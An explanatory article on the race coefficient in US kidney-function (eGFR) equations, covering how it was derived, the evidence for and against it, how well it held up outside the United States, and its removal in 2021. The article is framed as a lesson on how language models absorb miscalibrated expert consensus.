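# How AI models absorb mistaken expert consensus: lessons from race-adjusted clinical equations

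## What were race-adjusted equations, and how did they become standard?

Race-adjusted clinical equations are formulas that give patients different results according to race, even when all their measurements are the same. The best-known ones estimate how well the kidneys work. For about two decades, the standard kidney equations in the United States multiplied the result by a fixed number, first about 1.2 and later 1.159, if the record described the patient as Black. Specialist societies endorsed these equations, and laboratories programmed them into their reporting systems. Lung specialists used similar corrections. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a kidney equation without race. By then the old formulas, and the reasons doctors gave for them, appeared in a large body of medical writing, and AI models trained on text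 have learned from it.

### What the equations estimate

The kidneys clean the blood through tiny filters called glomeruli. The glomerular filtration rate, or GFR, is the volume they filter per minute, scaled to a standard body surface of 1.73 square metres. *Assessing Kidney Function* (Stevens, Coresh and colleagues, 2006) gives the normal value as about 130 millilitres per minute in young men and 120 in young women, declining with age. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease when GFR stays under 60 for three months, or when they find other lasting signs of damage, such as protein in the urine. A patient whose GFR is under 30 should see a kidney specialist, and at about 20 doctors start to consider a transplant.

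Staff can measure GFR directly by injecting a marker that the kidneys filter out, such as iothalamate, and tracking how fast it leaves the blood or appears in the urine. The result is called measured GFR. Ordinary clinics seldom use the procedure because it is expensive and awkward, and has shown an error of 5 to 20% in research studies.

They rely on creatinine instead. Khader, Kamath and colleagues (2025) explain in *Kidney function estimation equations* that muscle cells turn creatine, part of their energy supply, into creatinine at a constant rate, and the kidneys remove it. When filtration slows, creatinine builds up in the blood. The creatinine level is roughly inversely proportional to the filtration rate, which makes the raw number hard to interpret. In an example from Stevens and colleagues, a 50-year-old white man loses 46 points of GFR as his creatinine rises from 1.0 to 2.0 milligrams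 per decilitre, but only 14 more as it rises from 2.0 to 3.0.

Creatinine levels also depend on things other than kidney function. Muscular people make more creatinine, and vegetarians and people who have lost a limb have less. Cooked meat raises the level, as does the antibiotic trimethoprim, which blocks another route by which creatinine leaves the body. Two people with the same creatinine level can therefore have rather different kidney function. Cystatin C, a small protein that the kidneys also clear, depends less on muscle, but even in 2021 few laboratories measured it routinely. An estimating equation is meant to reduce the uncertainty in creatinine readings by using easily obtained facts: age, sex and, in the equations at issue here, race. Its output is called estimated GFR, or eGFR.

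### How a regression yields a coefficient

Suppose researchers have measured both creatinine and GFR in a group of people. A regression finds the formula whose predictions come closest overall to the measured values. The researchers choose which variables to include, and the regression calculates the weight of each. Kidney researchers run the regression on logarithms because errors grow with GFR, and taking logarithms makes them more even. Adding on a logarithmic scale is the same as multiplying on the ordinary scale, so a yes-or-no variable such as sex becomes a multiplier in the formula.

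Here is the most widely used result, in the version that Levey, Coresh and colleagues (2006), in *Using Standardized Serum Creatinine Values*, gave for recalibrated creatinine tests (the constant had been 186 before):

eGFR = 175 × creatinine^−1.154 × age^−0.203 × 0.742 (if female) × 1.212 (if Black)

The last number is the race coefficient, which adds 0.192 on the logarithmic scale. It means that participants in the Black group had, on average, a measured GFR about 21% higher than other participants of the same age, sex and creatinine. A difference in muscle, diet, medication or the way the study recruited each group would produce such a number, and the regression cannot separate these causes. A group average also doesn't establish how any one member of the group compares with a patient outside it.

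### The 1999 study

The data came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, a trial that tested whether eating less protein and strictly controlling blood pressure would slow kidney disease. Its staff measured GFR in 1,628 patients at the start. Andrew Levey, a kidney specialist in Boston, and his co-workers used these measurements to build an equation, which they published in *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* (1999). They fitted it on 1,070 of the patients, picked at random, and tested it on the other 558.

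Levey and his co-workers later described the participants in more detail. The investigators judged that all of them had chronic kidney disease, and only 34 had a measured GFR above 90. Diabetes is a leading cause of kidney disease, yet only 99 participants (6%) had it. Only 197 (12%) were African American. Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023) report in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* that the analysis counted 87 Hispanic, 17 Asian and 23 other participants as white. The coefficient therefore compares the 197 African Americans with everyone else in the trial.

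It is also unclear how those 197 came to be in the Black group. In 2006 Levey and colleagues wrote that study personnel had assigned ethnicity "without explicit criteria, probably by examination of skin color". Howard, in *How Bias Persists*, reports that a correction in March 2021 replaced this sentence, without explanation, with one saying that participants had identified their own ethnicity. A staff member's impression of someone's ethnicity is a different variable from that person's own statement of it.

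Mohottige and colleagues list sixteen candidate variables for the equation, including ethnicity, height, blood pressure and phosphorus in the urine. A national survey of 18,723 people had already found higher creatinine in Black Americans, for reasons nobody had established, which helps explain why race was considered. Levey's group used stepwise regression, which keeps or drops variables according to how much they add to the prediction. It kept ethnicity, along with creatinine, age, sex, and blood levels of urea and albumin. Muscle mass was not a candidate because the study had not measured it.

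The first equation used all six of these variables, and its race coefficient was 1.180. In 2000 the group dropped urea and albumin to make the formula easier to use, and the coefficient rose to 1.212. The patients were the same, so part of the apparent difference in Black patients' bodies was due to which other variables the formula included.

### The muscle-mass explanation

After finding the association, Levey's group supported it with one sentence, which said earlier studies had shown that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons". More muscle produces more creatinine, so by this reasoning a Black patient with a given creatinine level would have better kidney function than that level indicated. Howard gives details of the three studies the group cited.

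A 1977 study compared the body composition of 47 Black adults with results for 67 white adults from a different study. A 1978 paper reported body measurements of 242 schoolchildren in Louisiana, 99 of them Black. The researchers had judged the children's race by eye. In 1990 a British rheumatology journal published a comparison of 30 Black and 30 white hospital workers. That paper was about creatine kinase, a muscle enzyme distinct from creatinine, and its title describes the racial difference as "unrelated to lean body mass". In *Why should we eliminate the Black race coefficient from eGFR equations?*, Franks counts 176 Black subjects across the three studies, including children, and calls the studies only tangentially related to the point.

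The claim could be true despite its poor references, and it has defenders. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* cites many other studies, including a national survey in which muscle mass averaged 11% higher in Black Americans than in white Americans. The article also stresses that the coefficient never implied that Black people had better kidneys, only that they had higher creatinine. If creatinine production rises in proportion to muscle mass, an 11% difference would justify a coefficient of about 1.13, based on the exponents in the equations. That is well below 1.212 but closer to the later 1.159.

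Franks, however, points to later research that corrected for height, weight, body mass index and an electrical measure of body composition, and still found the association with Black race. Muscle may well explain part of the association, but it does not seem to explain all of it. Even if the average had been sound, it would have been odd to apply it to individuals whose build a doctor could see, because a frail 80-year-old Black patient got the same multiplier as a Black athlete.

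### The 2009 equation

The MDRD equation gave values that were too low for people with healthy or nearly healthy kidneys. The Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI), a research group with US federal funding, published a successor in 2009. It pooled ten studies with 8,254 participants, nearly a third of them Black, and checked the result in 3,896 people from sixteen other studies. In full, the equation reads:

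eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ κ)^p × 0.993^age × S × R

The race coefficient R is 1.159 for a patient recorded as Black and 1 for everyone else. S is 1.018 for women and 1 for men. Creatinine is in milligrams per decilitre, and the constant κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. When creatinine is above κ, the exponent p is −1.209 for both sexes; at or below κ, it is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The slope is therefore gentle below κ and steep above it, which corrected most of the error at high GFR.

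This time every candidate model included race from the start, along with creatinine, age and sex, following the MDRD equation. Other variables, such as weight and diabetes, were added only if they improved the fit. The new data also included the MDRD patients. Mohottige and colleagues note that one large source of Black participants was a study of 1,807 African Americans who had high blood pressure and reduced kidney function but no diabetes, and nearly half of whom lived on less than $15,000 a year. This group seems unlikely to represent Black Americans in general. CKD-EPI again described race as a stand-in for muscle, among other things. Franks finds that it cited no new evidence for this, and Khader and colleagues list incomplete data on muscle mass among the equation's limitations.

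### One patient, two results

Take a man of 60 whose creatinine is 3.4. For a man κ is 0.9, and 3.4 divided by 0.9 is 3.78, which raised to the power −1.209 gives 0.2005. The age term is 0.9929^60, or 0.652, if one uses the four-decimal factor that CKD-EPI printed later. Multiplying 141 by 0.2005 and by 0.652 gives an eGFR of 18.4. If his record says he is Black, the last term applies, and 18.4 becomes 21.4. (With the rounded factor of 0.993 the two figures are 18.5 and 21.5.)

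The three-point gap matters because it straddles the threshold for a kidney transplant referral. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* that American doctors may refer a patient for a transplant when dialysis begins or when eGFR drops below 20. A value of 20 or less also lets a patient who is not on dialysis start to accumulate waiting time. The man with an eGFR of 18.4 therefore qualifies, but the man with 21.4 does not, even though both values come from the same blood sample. Under the formula, a 60-year-old man reaches an eGFR of 20 at a creatinine of about 3.18 without the race coefficient and about 3.59 with it, some 13% higher.

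### From a regression result to a rule

Doctors had good reasons to want the MDRD equation. The earlier formula, Cockcroft–Gault, was published in 1976 and based on data from 249 men. In the MDRD patients, 90% of the new equation's estimates came within 30% of measured GFR, compared with 60% for Cockcroft–Gault, or 83% after correcting for its known tendency to overestimate. The new equation had an advantage in this comparison because it had been developed on the same patients, but studies elsewhere mostly found it as good or better. Mohottige and colleagues recall that many also saw it as a step towards equity because its developers had included Black patients and women.

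These equations then became standard through institutional guidance, meaning the recommendations of specialist societies and health agencies and the textbooks and software that repeat them. In 2002 the National Kidney Foundation's guideline told doctors to estimate GFR from an equation, and named the MDRD equation as a suitable one. In 2006 Levey and colleagues cited an Australasian working group, the health ministry of British Columbia, a French health insurer and a bill in the New Jersey senate, all calling for laboratories to report eGFR. They wrote that guidelines at the time recommended reporting it whenever a laboratory measured creatinine.

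That is a much larger population than the one in the trial. The conclusion of *A more accurate method to estimate glomerular filtration rate from serum creatinine* had claimed better accuracy "in our study group". Stevens and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the equation, repeated in 2006 that a formula from one population needs testing in others, and Levey and colleagues warned against relying on it in apparently healthy people and in people with little muscle. But a recommendation to report eGFR with every creatinine test covers all of those people, and warnings published in journals do not automatically appear with the result on a laboratory report.

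Claims about the cause were also becoming less tentative. Stevens and colleagues still wrote that higher creatinine in Black people was "partly" due to muscle, but a table of factors that affect creatinine in the same article lists "Black" with the entry "Increased", in the same format as muscular build and cooked meat.

The equation next spread through laboratories. The US government's National Kidney Disease Education Program (NKDEP) "strongly encourages" them to report eGFR automatically, and describes the MDRD equation as reliable in adults when age, gender and race are known. For laboratories whose computers could not pick out suitable patients, NKDEP suggested reporting eGFR for everyone and letting the clinician decide whether the result fitted the case. This left the decision to busy doctors rather than to the people who knew the equation best. By 2007, 50% of American laboratories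 reported eGFR, according to a timeline of the equation's history in Powe (2020).

Laboratories often do not know a patient's race, so many reports gave two results. Fistula First, an American programme for better dialysis care, offered model wording that gave a GFR of 57 if African-American and 47 if non-African-American. Doctors had to choose between two whole numbers with no margin of error, although one estimate in ten had missed the measured value by more than 30% even among the trial's own patients. Franks notes that the choice left out patients of mixed ancestry, and that some doctors may have made it based on appearance. Copying also introduced errors. Fistula First's other example gives 51 for a 30-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.3 who is not African-American, but the formula of the time gives about 69 for him and 51 for a woman of the same age and creatinine level.

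Calculators presented the race adjustment even more simply. The National Kidney Foundation's *MDRD Study Equation* page prints the term as "1.212 [if Black]", and anyone filling in such a form enters race as one more input alongside age and creatinine. Franks records that the international guideline body KDIGO recommended the CKD-EPI equation in 2012, and that the National Kidney Foundation's own guideline programme did so in 2014. A second generation of software then used the race coefficient at its new value.

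Medical schools taught it too. *Students' perceptions on race in medical education and healthcare* describes students learning that kidney and lung values need a racial adjustment, with muscle as the reason, and attributes the idea's wide acceptance to the size of the MDRD study and its direct measurements of GFR. Those measurements supported the association but did not test whether muscle explained it. In 1999, researchers found the association first and then offered the explanation, with little evidence for it. Students were taught the explanation first, that Black people have more muscle and therefore more creatinine, and then the multiplier as its consequence. In that order, the coefficient looks like a deduction from physiology, and a student has little reason to ask how large the sample was.

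### A miscalibrated consensus

We call this outcome a miscalibrated consensus, meaning a position that expert bodies hold with more confidence, or apply more widely, than the evidence supports. Such a position need not be plainly false. Black participants in these studies did have higher creatinine, on average, at the same measured GFR. The mistake was to treat one cause of that difference as known and to apply the average to tens of millions of people whom the studies did not represent. This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith, and most of the steps look reasonable individually.

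Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are trained on this material all together, after it has accumulated. They produce text by predicting what comes next. In pretraining, developers train them to predict a very large body of writing; in post-training, they shape the models' answers with examples, ratings and rewards. The pretraining text can include guidelines, calculator pages, lecture notes and journal articles, each as a separate document. Training on prediction alone does not particularly reward a model for recognizing that every page with the number 1.212 on it traces back to the same 197 patients.

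## What was wrong with the kidney equation?

People who call the race-adjusted kidney equation wrong can mean four things. They may mean that its estimates were inaccurate, or that doctors had no good support for the muscle-mass explanation. They may object that laboratories applied an American average to people nobody had studied. Or they may disagree with a value judgement. Every equation is sometimes wrong, so somebody has to decide whether missing kidney disease is worse than diagnosing it falsely, and for whom. These faults can occur separately. For example, an equation can predict well in the United States even if doctors there explain it badly, and still be inaccurate in South Africa.

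### Were the estimates inaccurate?

CKD-EPI, the research group behind the 2009 equation, published the most direct test in 2021. It compared three ways of estimating GFR from creatinine: the 2009 equation as it stood, the same equation with the race coefficient simply dropped, and a new race-free equation. To get the new one, the group went back to the 8,254 people whose data had produced the 2009 equation and repeated the regression without race. It then checked all three against measured GFR in 4,050 people from twelve other studies, 579 of them Black. The race-free equation reads:

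eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ κ)^p × 0.9938^age × S

κ is again 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. When creatinine is above κ, the exponent p is −1.200; otherwise, it is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men. S is 1.012 for women and 1 for men. For the 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.4, the result is 19.8. The 2009 equation gave 18.4, or 21.4 if his record listed him as Black.

The table shows each equation's median error in the 4,050 people, in GFR points, and the share of estimates that fell within 30% of measured GFR. It includes equations that use cystatin C.

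| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Differential bias | Within 30% (Black / other) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 | 85.1% / 89.5% |
| Creatinine, 2009, coefficient dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 | 86.4% / 89.5% |
| Creatinine, 2021, race-free | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 | 87.2% / 86.5% |
| Cystatin C, 2012, never had race | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 | 84.6% / 88.9% |
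| Both markers, 2012, with race | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 | 88.6% / 92.4% |
| Both markers, 2021, race-free | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 | 90.5% / 90.8% |

The old equation overestimated GFR in Black participants by 3.7 points. Dropping the race coefficient, as some hospitals had already done, replaced that error with an underestimate nearly twice as large. The race-free equation underestimates GFR in Black participants by about as much as the old equation overestimated it, and it overestimates GFR by 3.9 points in everyone else. Differential bias, the gap between the two groups' errors, rose from 3.2 to 7.6 points and changed direction, so Black patients now look sicker, rather than healthier, than other patients with the same measured GFR.

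The three creatinine equations perform almost equally well on coarser measures. The old equation put 63% of Black participants in the correct stage of kidney function, compared with 59% for the version without its race coefficient and 62% for the race-free equation.

Even the 3.7 figure is open to doubt, because researchers measure GFR with several markers and methods that do not agree exactly. When CKD-EPI adjusted the new measurements to match those in the original studies, the old equation was unbiased in Black participants and its estimates were too low for everyone else. The difference in bias between the two groups stayed the same. So it is uncertain whether the 2009 equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function in absolute terms, but it did place them somewhat too high relative to other patients. A rough calculation from the group averages suggests that a coefficient of about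 1.1, rather than the equation's 1.159, would have removed that difference.

The equation tested here was also the better of the two old ones. By 2013, according to Powe's timeline, 90% of American laboratories were reporting eGFR, most of them with the MDRD equation. Its race coefficient of 1.212 was even larger, and probably raised Black patients' results further above other patients'.

A second study, published alongside CKD-EPI's, looked only at people with kidney disease. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, studied 1,248 participants, 458 of them Black, from the Chronic Renal Insufficiency Cohort (CRIC), an American study that began in 2003. The average measured GFR across the sample was 48. The researchers fitted new equations on two-thirds of the sample and tested them on the rest. The best race coefficient in this cohort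 was 1.128. An equation without race underestimated Black participants' GFR by 4.0 points, compared with 1.1 points for one that included race. Leaving race out also reduced the share of their estimates within 10% of measured GFR from 42% to 31%, though the share within 30% stayed at 86%. Hsu and colleagues concluded that their data did not support removing race from creatinine-based equations.

In contrast, *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (2021), another analysis of Black participants in the same cohort, found that the 2009 equation fitted worse with its race coefficient when GFR was low, near the threshold for a transplant referral. *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration* (Umeukeje, Koonce and colleagues, 2022) reports that for 311 participants whose measured GFR was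 between 15 and 45, the estimates were 3.1 points too high with the coefficient and 1.7 too low without it. Without the coefficient, Black participants also reached an eGFR below 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner.

Part of this conflict comes from how the researchers selected patients. If they select people with a low measured GFR, an imperfect estimate tends to be higher than the measurement, whatever the patients' race, because creatinine only partly reflects how low their GFR is. Selecting people by their estimates does not have this effect. Both approaches are valid. A doctor has only the estimate and wants to know what it implies, while a patient with a true GFR of 19 wants to know how likely the equation is to miss it.

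All of these differences are small compared with the error in an individual's estimate. Yan, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, reviewed twelve studies with 44,721 participants. Six of the studies compared Black and non-Black patients. In Black patients, the creatinine equations ranged from 9.0 points too high to 12.3 too low. The pooled average, 2.1 too low, means little because it combines equations with and without race, whose errors partly cancel. Yan and colleagues conclude that the general inaccuracy of creatinine equations is at least as large as the effect of the race term. For someone with a true GFR of 20, an estimate "within 30%" can be anything from 14 to 26, a much wider range than the three-point difference between our 60-year-old's two results.

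Repeating a creatinine test averages out noise in the laboratory's measurement, but if a patient has unusually little muscle, every test will mislead in the same direction. Defenders of the coefficient are therefore only partly right when they reply that doctors can average out random error this way, while a bias remains.

### Did muscle explain the difference?

Hsu and colleagues could also test the muscle-mass explanation, because the CRIC study had recorded body composition, diet and the amount of creatinine in a day's urine. At the same age, sex and measured GFR, Black participants had 10.7% more creatinine in the blood. They were heavier on average, had more fat-free mass and excreted more creatinine, which fits the idea that they produced more creatinine.

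If muscle fully explained the race coefficient, the coefficient should disappear once the equation includes muscle. It started at 12.8%. Adding height alone reduced it to 12.0%, and adding fat-free mass alone, which staff estimated by passing a weak electric current through the body, reduced it to 12.4%. Urinary creatinine reduced it to 10.7%, and another electrical measure of body composition reduced it to 10.5%. With the best combination of these variables, 8.7% remained. Body composition and creatinine excretion accounted for about a third of the difference in this cohort.

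Some other explanations also lacked support. Black participants reported eating less protein than others, so meat is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers found no difference in how much creatinine the kidneys secreted by the route that bypasses the filters, but they did not measure how much leaves through the gut.

An equation that used the percentage of African genetic ancestry performed almost identically to one that used race. However, median African ancestry was 82.6% in Black participants and 0.2% in everyone else. When two variables overlap this heavily, a regression cannot separate the effect of genes from that of other things that go with being Black in America, such as poverty, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. Earlier studies had found that creatinine rises with the degree of African ancestry among African Americans, which is better evidence of something inherited. But those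 studies lacked measured GFR, so differences in kidney function could have produced the pattern.

Paul Williams, a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, defends the muscle explanation in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*. He points out that the electrical method measures muscle poorly, so adjusting for its results removes only part of muscle's effect. He prefers a French study that measured the cross-section of the lower back muscles on CT scans. In that study, muscle accounted for almost all of the difference in creatinine between Black and white patients. He also cites a study of men on dialysis, in which the treatment removed about 40% more creatinine per week from Black men than from white men of the same age and weight. Since these patients' kidneys hardly work, the extra creatinine must come from higher production.

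The dialysis result is good evidence for higher creatinine production, though muscle mass may not be the only cause. The French study was fairly small, and its averages fit the theory only loosely, since Black men had about 12% more muscle area than white men but about 24% more creatinine in the blood. Muscle probably explains a substantial part of the difference. But even Levey, who had led the 1999 study, wrote with four colleagues in *Kidney Disease, Race, and GFR Estimation* (2020) that the reasons for the difference were "only partly understood".

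Williams is right that discrediting the muscle-mass explanation does not make the coefficient wrong, because the coefficient came from a regression. Critics often miss this. But without knowing the actual cause, nobody can say which other populations share it, so the coefficient is harder to apply elsewhere.

### Cystatin C

Measuring cystatin C in the blood instead of creatinine largely avoids the problem. Among CRIC participants of the same age, sex and measured GFR, cystatin C levels differed by only 0.03% between Black participants and others, which is effectively zero. Estimates from an equation with cystatin C, age and sex were 0.3 points too low in both groups. For Black participants, 41% of these estimates fell within 10% of measured GFR, about the same share as with an equation that used creatinine and race. Adding race or ancestry to the cystatin C equation did not improve it.

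CKD-EPI also found almost no bias in either group with its cystatin C equation, although it was no more precise than the creatinine equations. Combining the two markers gave the most accurate estimates, and the race-free combined equation has less than half the differential bias of the race-free creatinine equation. In the pooled results of Yan and colleagues, estimates from cystatin C alone were 0.5 points too high in Black patients and 0.1 too low in others. In one study of older adults, however, the estimates were 4.7 points too high in the 139 Black participants.

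CKD-EPI published its cystatin C equations in 2012, so for nine years a nearly unbiased method without race existed alongside the standard one. International guidelines recommended the cystatin C test only to confirm a doubtful result. It cost more, and laboratories had not yet standardized it. The 2012 equation that combined creatinine and cystatin C still had a race coefficient, but it was only 1.08, because adding cystatin C removed much of the need to adjust for race.

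### Did the coefficient apply outside the United States?

The race coefficient mostly did not make the equations more accurate for Black adults outside the populations from which researchers had derived them. *On the Basis of Race*, a review from January 2021, found evidence for the coefficient only in those original populations. Umeukeje and colleagues then searched for every study up to May 2021 that had compared the equations, with and without the coefficient, with measured GFR in Black adults. They found twelve studies, six from Africa, three from the United States, two from Europe and one from Brazil. The table gives the typical error in seven of them, in GFR points.

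| Black participants | Equation | With coefficient | Without coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Congo and Ivory Coast, 494 adults | 2009 | 13.3 too high | 0.0 |
| South Africa, 100 with or at risk of kidney disease | MDRD | 13.1 too high | 1.9 too high |
| South Africa, 97 with untreated HIV | 2009 | 26.7 too high | 10.2 too high |
| United Kingdom, 266 hospital patients | 2009 | 20.0 too high | 7.0 too high |
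| Brazil, 61 with kidney disease | 2009 | 3.2 too high | 0.5 too low |
| United States, HIV-negative adults | 2009 | 5.1 too high | 8.2 too low |
| United States, 2,601 from the original data | 2009 | 0.0 | 4.0 too low |

In the Congolese and Ivorian study, the share of estimates within 30% of measured GFR rose from 65% to 78% without the coefficient. The review found that removing it reduced bias in ten of eleven studies of the 2009 equation and in all seven studies of the MDRD equation. This count slightly overstates the case for removal, because the ten include the American study in the table, where the error shrank in people with HIV but grew in those without it. The eleventh study used the data from which CKD-EPI had built the equation, so the equation was bound to fit well there.

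Umeukeje and colleagues also warn that sick people often lose muscle, which lowers their creatinine and makes any creatinine equation overestimate their GFR. Removing the race coefficient lowers the estimate and brings it nearer the truth, but only because one error offsets another. This may well have happened among the South Africans with HIV and the British hospital patients, whose estimates were still 7 to 10 points too high without the coefficient. It is less likely among the Congolese and Ivorian participants, many of whom were healthy.

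The Brazilian evidence is thinner. *No Race-Ethnicity Adjustment in CKD-EPI Equations Is Required for Estimating Glomerular Filtration* (2020) compared estimated with measured GFR in 100 patients, 61 of them Black or of mixed race. Among the 73 whose measured GFR was below 60, the equation overestimated GFR by 1.8 points with the race adjustment and 0.1 without it, so the adjustment made little difference to them. The broader objection in Brazil is that a yes-or-no race variable cannot represent the population's mixed ancestry. *Critical analysis of the estimated glomerular filtration rate* (2025) notes that most Brazilians have both European and African ancestors, whatever race they report, and that many also have Amerindian ones.

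Paul Williams argues that the African results are compatible with the American coefficient because Africans may have less muscle than Black Americans, and so make less creatinine and need no upward correction. In one comparison, fat-free mass averaged about 47 kilograms in Black Ghanaians and South Africans and 59 in Black Americans. He also cites a validation study in Paris in which the 2009 equation, with its coefficient, was nearly exact for Black patients.

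This is plausible, but it means the critics were right about how widely the coefficient applies. If build explains why the coefficient works in Chicago and fails in Kinshasa, then "Black" was a proxy for the build of one particular population. Yet the equation applied the coefficient to every Black patient, and an international guideline had recommended it without limiting the coefficient to Americans. A doctor in London with patients from Lagos, Kingston and Atlanta had no way of knowing which of them it applied to.

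### The case for keeping race

Williams starts from the principle that patients with the same kidney function should receive the same treatment. Creatinine is only a sign of kidney function. If a Black man and a white man have the same creatinine level, but the Black man's true GFR is probably higher, then an equation that gave them the same result would lead to the Black man being diagnosed or referred at a better level of kidney function. On this view, the old equation treated the two men equally, and people who say it denied care to Black patients are confusing creatinine levels with kidney disease.

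This argument is correct about group averages, and the American data support it, though with a somewhat smaller coefficient than the official one. Williams found fifty articles calling for the coefficient's removal and no published rebuttal of their specific arguments, which suggests the debate had become rather one-sided.

Williams's evidence from patients' later health is weaker. Among Black veterans whom the 2009 equation placed at stage 3 or worse, 15.2 per 1,000 needed dialysis or a transplant each year. Under the 2021 equation, which puts more Black veterans in that category, the rate was 10.5. Williams infers that the added veterans did not have kidney disease, but they are at the mild end of the range, and adding mild cases lowers a group's average risk even when every diagnosis is correct. He also cites Italians whom the new equation moved out of the disease category. They died at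 about the same rate as those who stayed in it and about six times as often as people without the disease. Age may explain much of that, since the new equation raises estimates of kidney function most in older people.

Levey and his four colleagues took a more moderate position in 2020. They expected that removing the coefficient would make estimates for Black patients too low, and CKD-EPI's test the following year confirmed this for the version that simply drops it. They proposed that doctors tell patients about the use of race, accommodate those who decline to state theirs, share decisions with patients and confirm doubtful results with cystatin C. They also wrote that they would prefer an equation without race if an equally good substitute existed. Their position was closer to the critics' than the tone of the debate implied, and much of the disagreement was about what to do before cystatin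 C became routine.

Critics replied that Black patients bore the harm of waiting. *race free biomarkers to quantify kidney function*, a commentary in a kidney journal, points out that Black Americans are less likely to see a kidney specialist or receive a transplant, and that their disease progresses faster. A correction that raises their estimated function "without biological justification" could delay care for people who already get it late. This is a serious argument, but it is about consequences, and it would hold even if the coefficient were exact. Someone who accepts it could instead keep the estimate and refer high-risk patients sooner. That would also get them earlier care without making the estimate less accurate, although doctors would have to state openly that they use a different threshold.

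Another reply is that race is a social category and so doesn't belong in a formula about the body. Williams answers that the variables in a regression need not be biological, and that age is an imperfect measure of ageing too. He is right that a social category can predict a blood test result. The comparison with age is less convincing, because a year is the same length everywhere, while who counts as Black and the average physical traits of that group vary from place to place.

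### Which errors matter?

Since creatinine differs between the groups, an equation that uses creatinine without race has to be wrong for at least one of them. The only choice is how to divide the error. In the race-free equation, the make-up of the data decided this. On the logarithmic scale the old race term was worth about 0.148. A regression that cannot see race spreads that amount over everyone, in proportion to the share of Black participants. With a share of 31.5% it adds about 0.047, which raises all estimates to about 5% above the old values for non-Black patients. (The other terms shift as well, so the exact change varies from patient to patient.)

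CKD-EPI tested the effect of varying the share of Black participants from zero to 100%. This changed the error in each group but not the gap between the groups. Williams objects that Black people make up only about 13% of the American population, and that using a higher share shifts error onto everyone else. The published defence is that the higher share is close to the proportion of Black adults among Americans with kidney failure, about 37%. More measurements of GFR could not settle which of these two populations the equation should suit best.

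The race-free equation changes when patients reach the transplant threshold, an eGFR of 20. Under the old equation, a 60-year-old man reached it at a creatinine of 3.59 if he was recorded as Black and 3.18 if he was not. Under the race-free equation, every 60-year-old man reaches it at about 3.38, so Black patients qualify earlier than before and other patients later.

The change affects more people at the threshold for diagnosis. CKD-EPI estimated that the race-free equation would raise the prevalence of chronic kidney disease among Black American adults from 14.3% to 16.3% and lower it among others from 11.7% to 10.3%. About 600,000 more Black adults and about 3 million fewer others would have the diagnosis. Williams cites a later estimate, based on more years of the same national survey, of 434,000 more Black adults and 5.51 million fewer others. Dropping the race coefficient from the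 old equation would have reclassified more Black patients. The NHS's *Clinical Implications of Removing Race From Estimates of Kidney Function*, a summary of a study of 9,522 Black adults, reports that prevalence would rise from 14.9% to 18.4% and that 29.1% of those who already had the disease would move to a more severe stage.

Reclassifying patients helps some and harms others. An earlier diagnosis can bring treatment that slows the disease and an earlier place on the transplant list. It can also lead a doctor to stop metformin, a common diabetes drug, or to avoid a scan that requires contrast dye. Patients who lose the diagnosis run the opposite risks, including drug doses too high for their kidneys.

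European laboratories weighed the same trade-off differently. *CYSTATIN C*, a 2024 review, reports that their federation still supports the 2009 equation, but without separate values for Black patients, citing Europe's smaller Black population. This keeps estimates accurate for the majority and leaves any remaining error with Black patients. The federation also recommends using cystatin C more often.

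### Errors of fact and choices

The difference behind the coefficient was real, and it appeared again in the CRIC data. But the consensus overstated its size, which was nearer 10 to 13% than 21% in the newer data, and teachers and guideline writers were too confident in attributing it to muscle. The clearest factual error was treating the coefficient as valid for Black people in general, since it made estimates worse in most of the African studies.

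Using race in the equation was a choice. The American Society of Nephrology has called race "not appropriate for use in clinical algorithms" because it is a social construct. That is a defensible position about what medicine should do, but it is not evidence that the old estimates were inaccurate. Relying on creatinine alone was also a choice, partly a financial one. That choice mattered most for accuracy, because the argument over race arose from a weakness of creatinine that cystatin C largely does not share.

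## What made institutions revise the kidney equation?

American institutions dropped the race coefficient between 2017 and 2023. Medical students and a few doctors started the change by asking why a kidney test used race at all. The national societies took up the question in 2020, when racism had become a subject of public argument. Accuracy cannot fully explain the change, because evidence about the coefficient's accuracy was mixed throughout and the main test of the alternatives appeared only in September 2021, on the day of the national recommendation.

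### A question in a Boston lecture

In 2015 Melanie Hoenig, a kidney specialist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, was teaching first-year students at Harvard Medical School about eGFR. One of them, Cameron Nutt, asked why the formula made kidneys look healthier in the group with the highest risk of kidney disease. *Confronting race in diagnosis*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), also names Danika Barry and Leo Eisenstein as classmates who pursued the question with him.

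The question is a weaker argument than it sounds, because a group can have more kidney failure and still have higher creatinine at the same GFR. Titus (2021), writing for a pathologists' magazine that May, reports that Hoenig had the usual answer about muscle mass ready. But the question prompted Hoenig and her students to review the studies behind both equations, and they found no compelling reason for the multiplier. Those studies had been in print for years, but few people had looked further because teachers had a ready explanation. It probably also helped that Harvard had replaced many lectures with discussion classes the year before.

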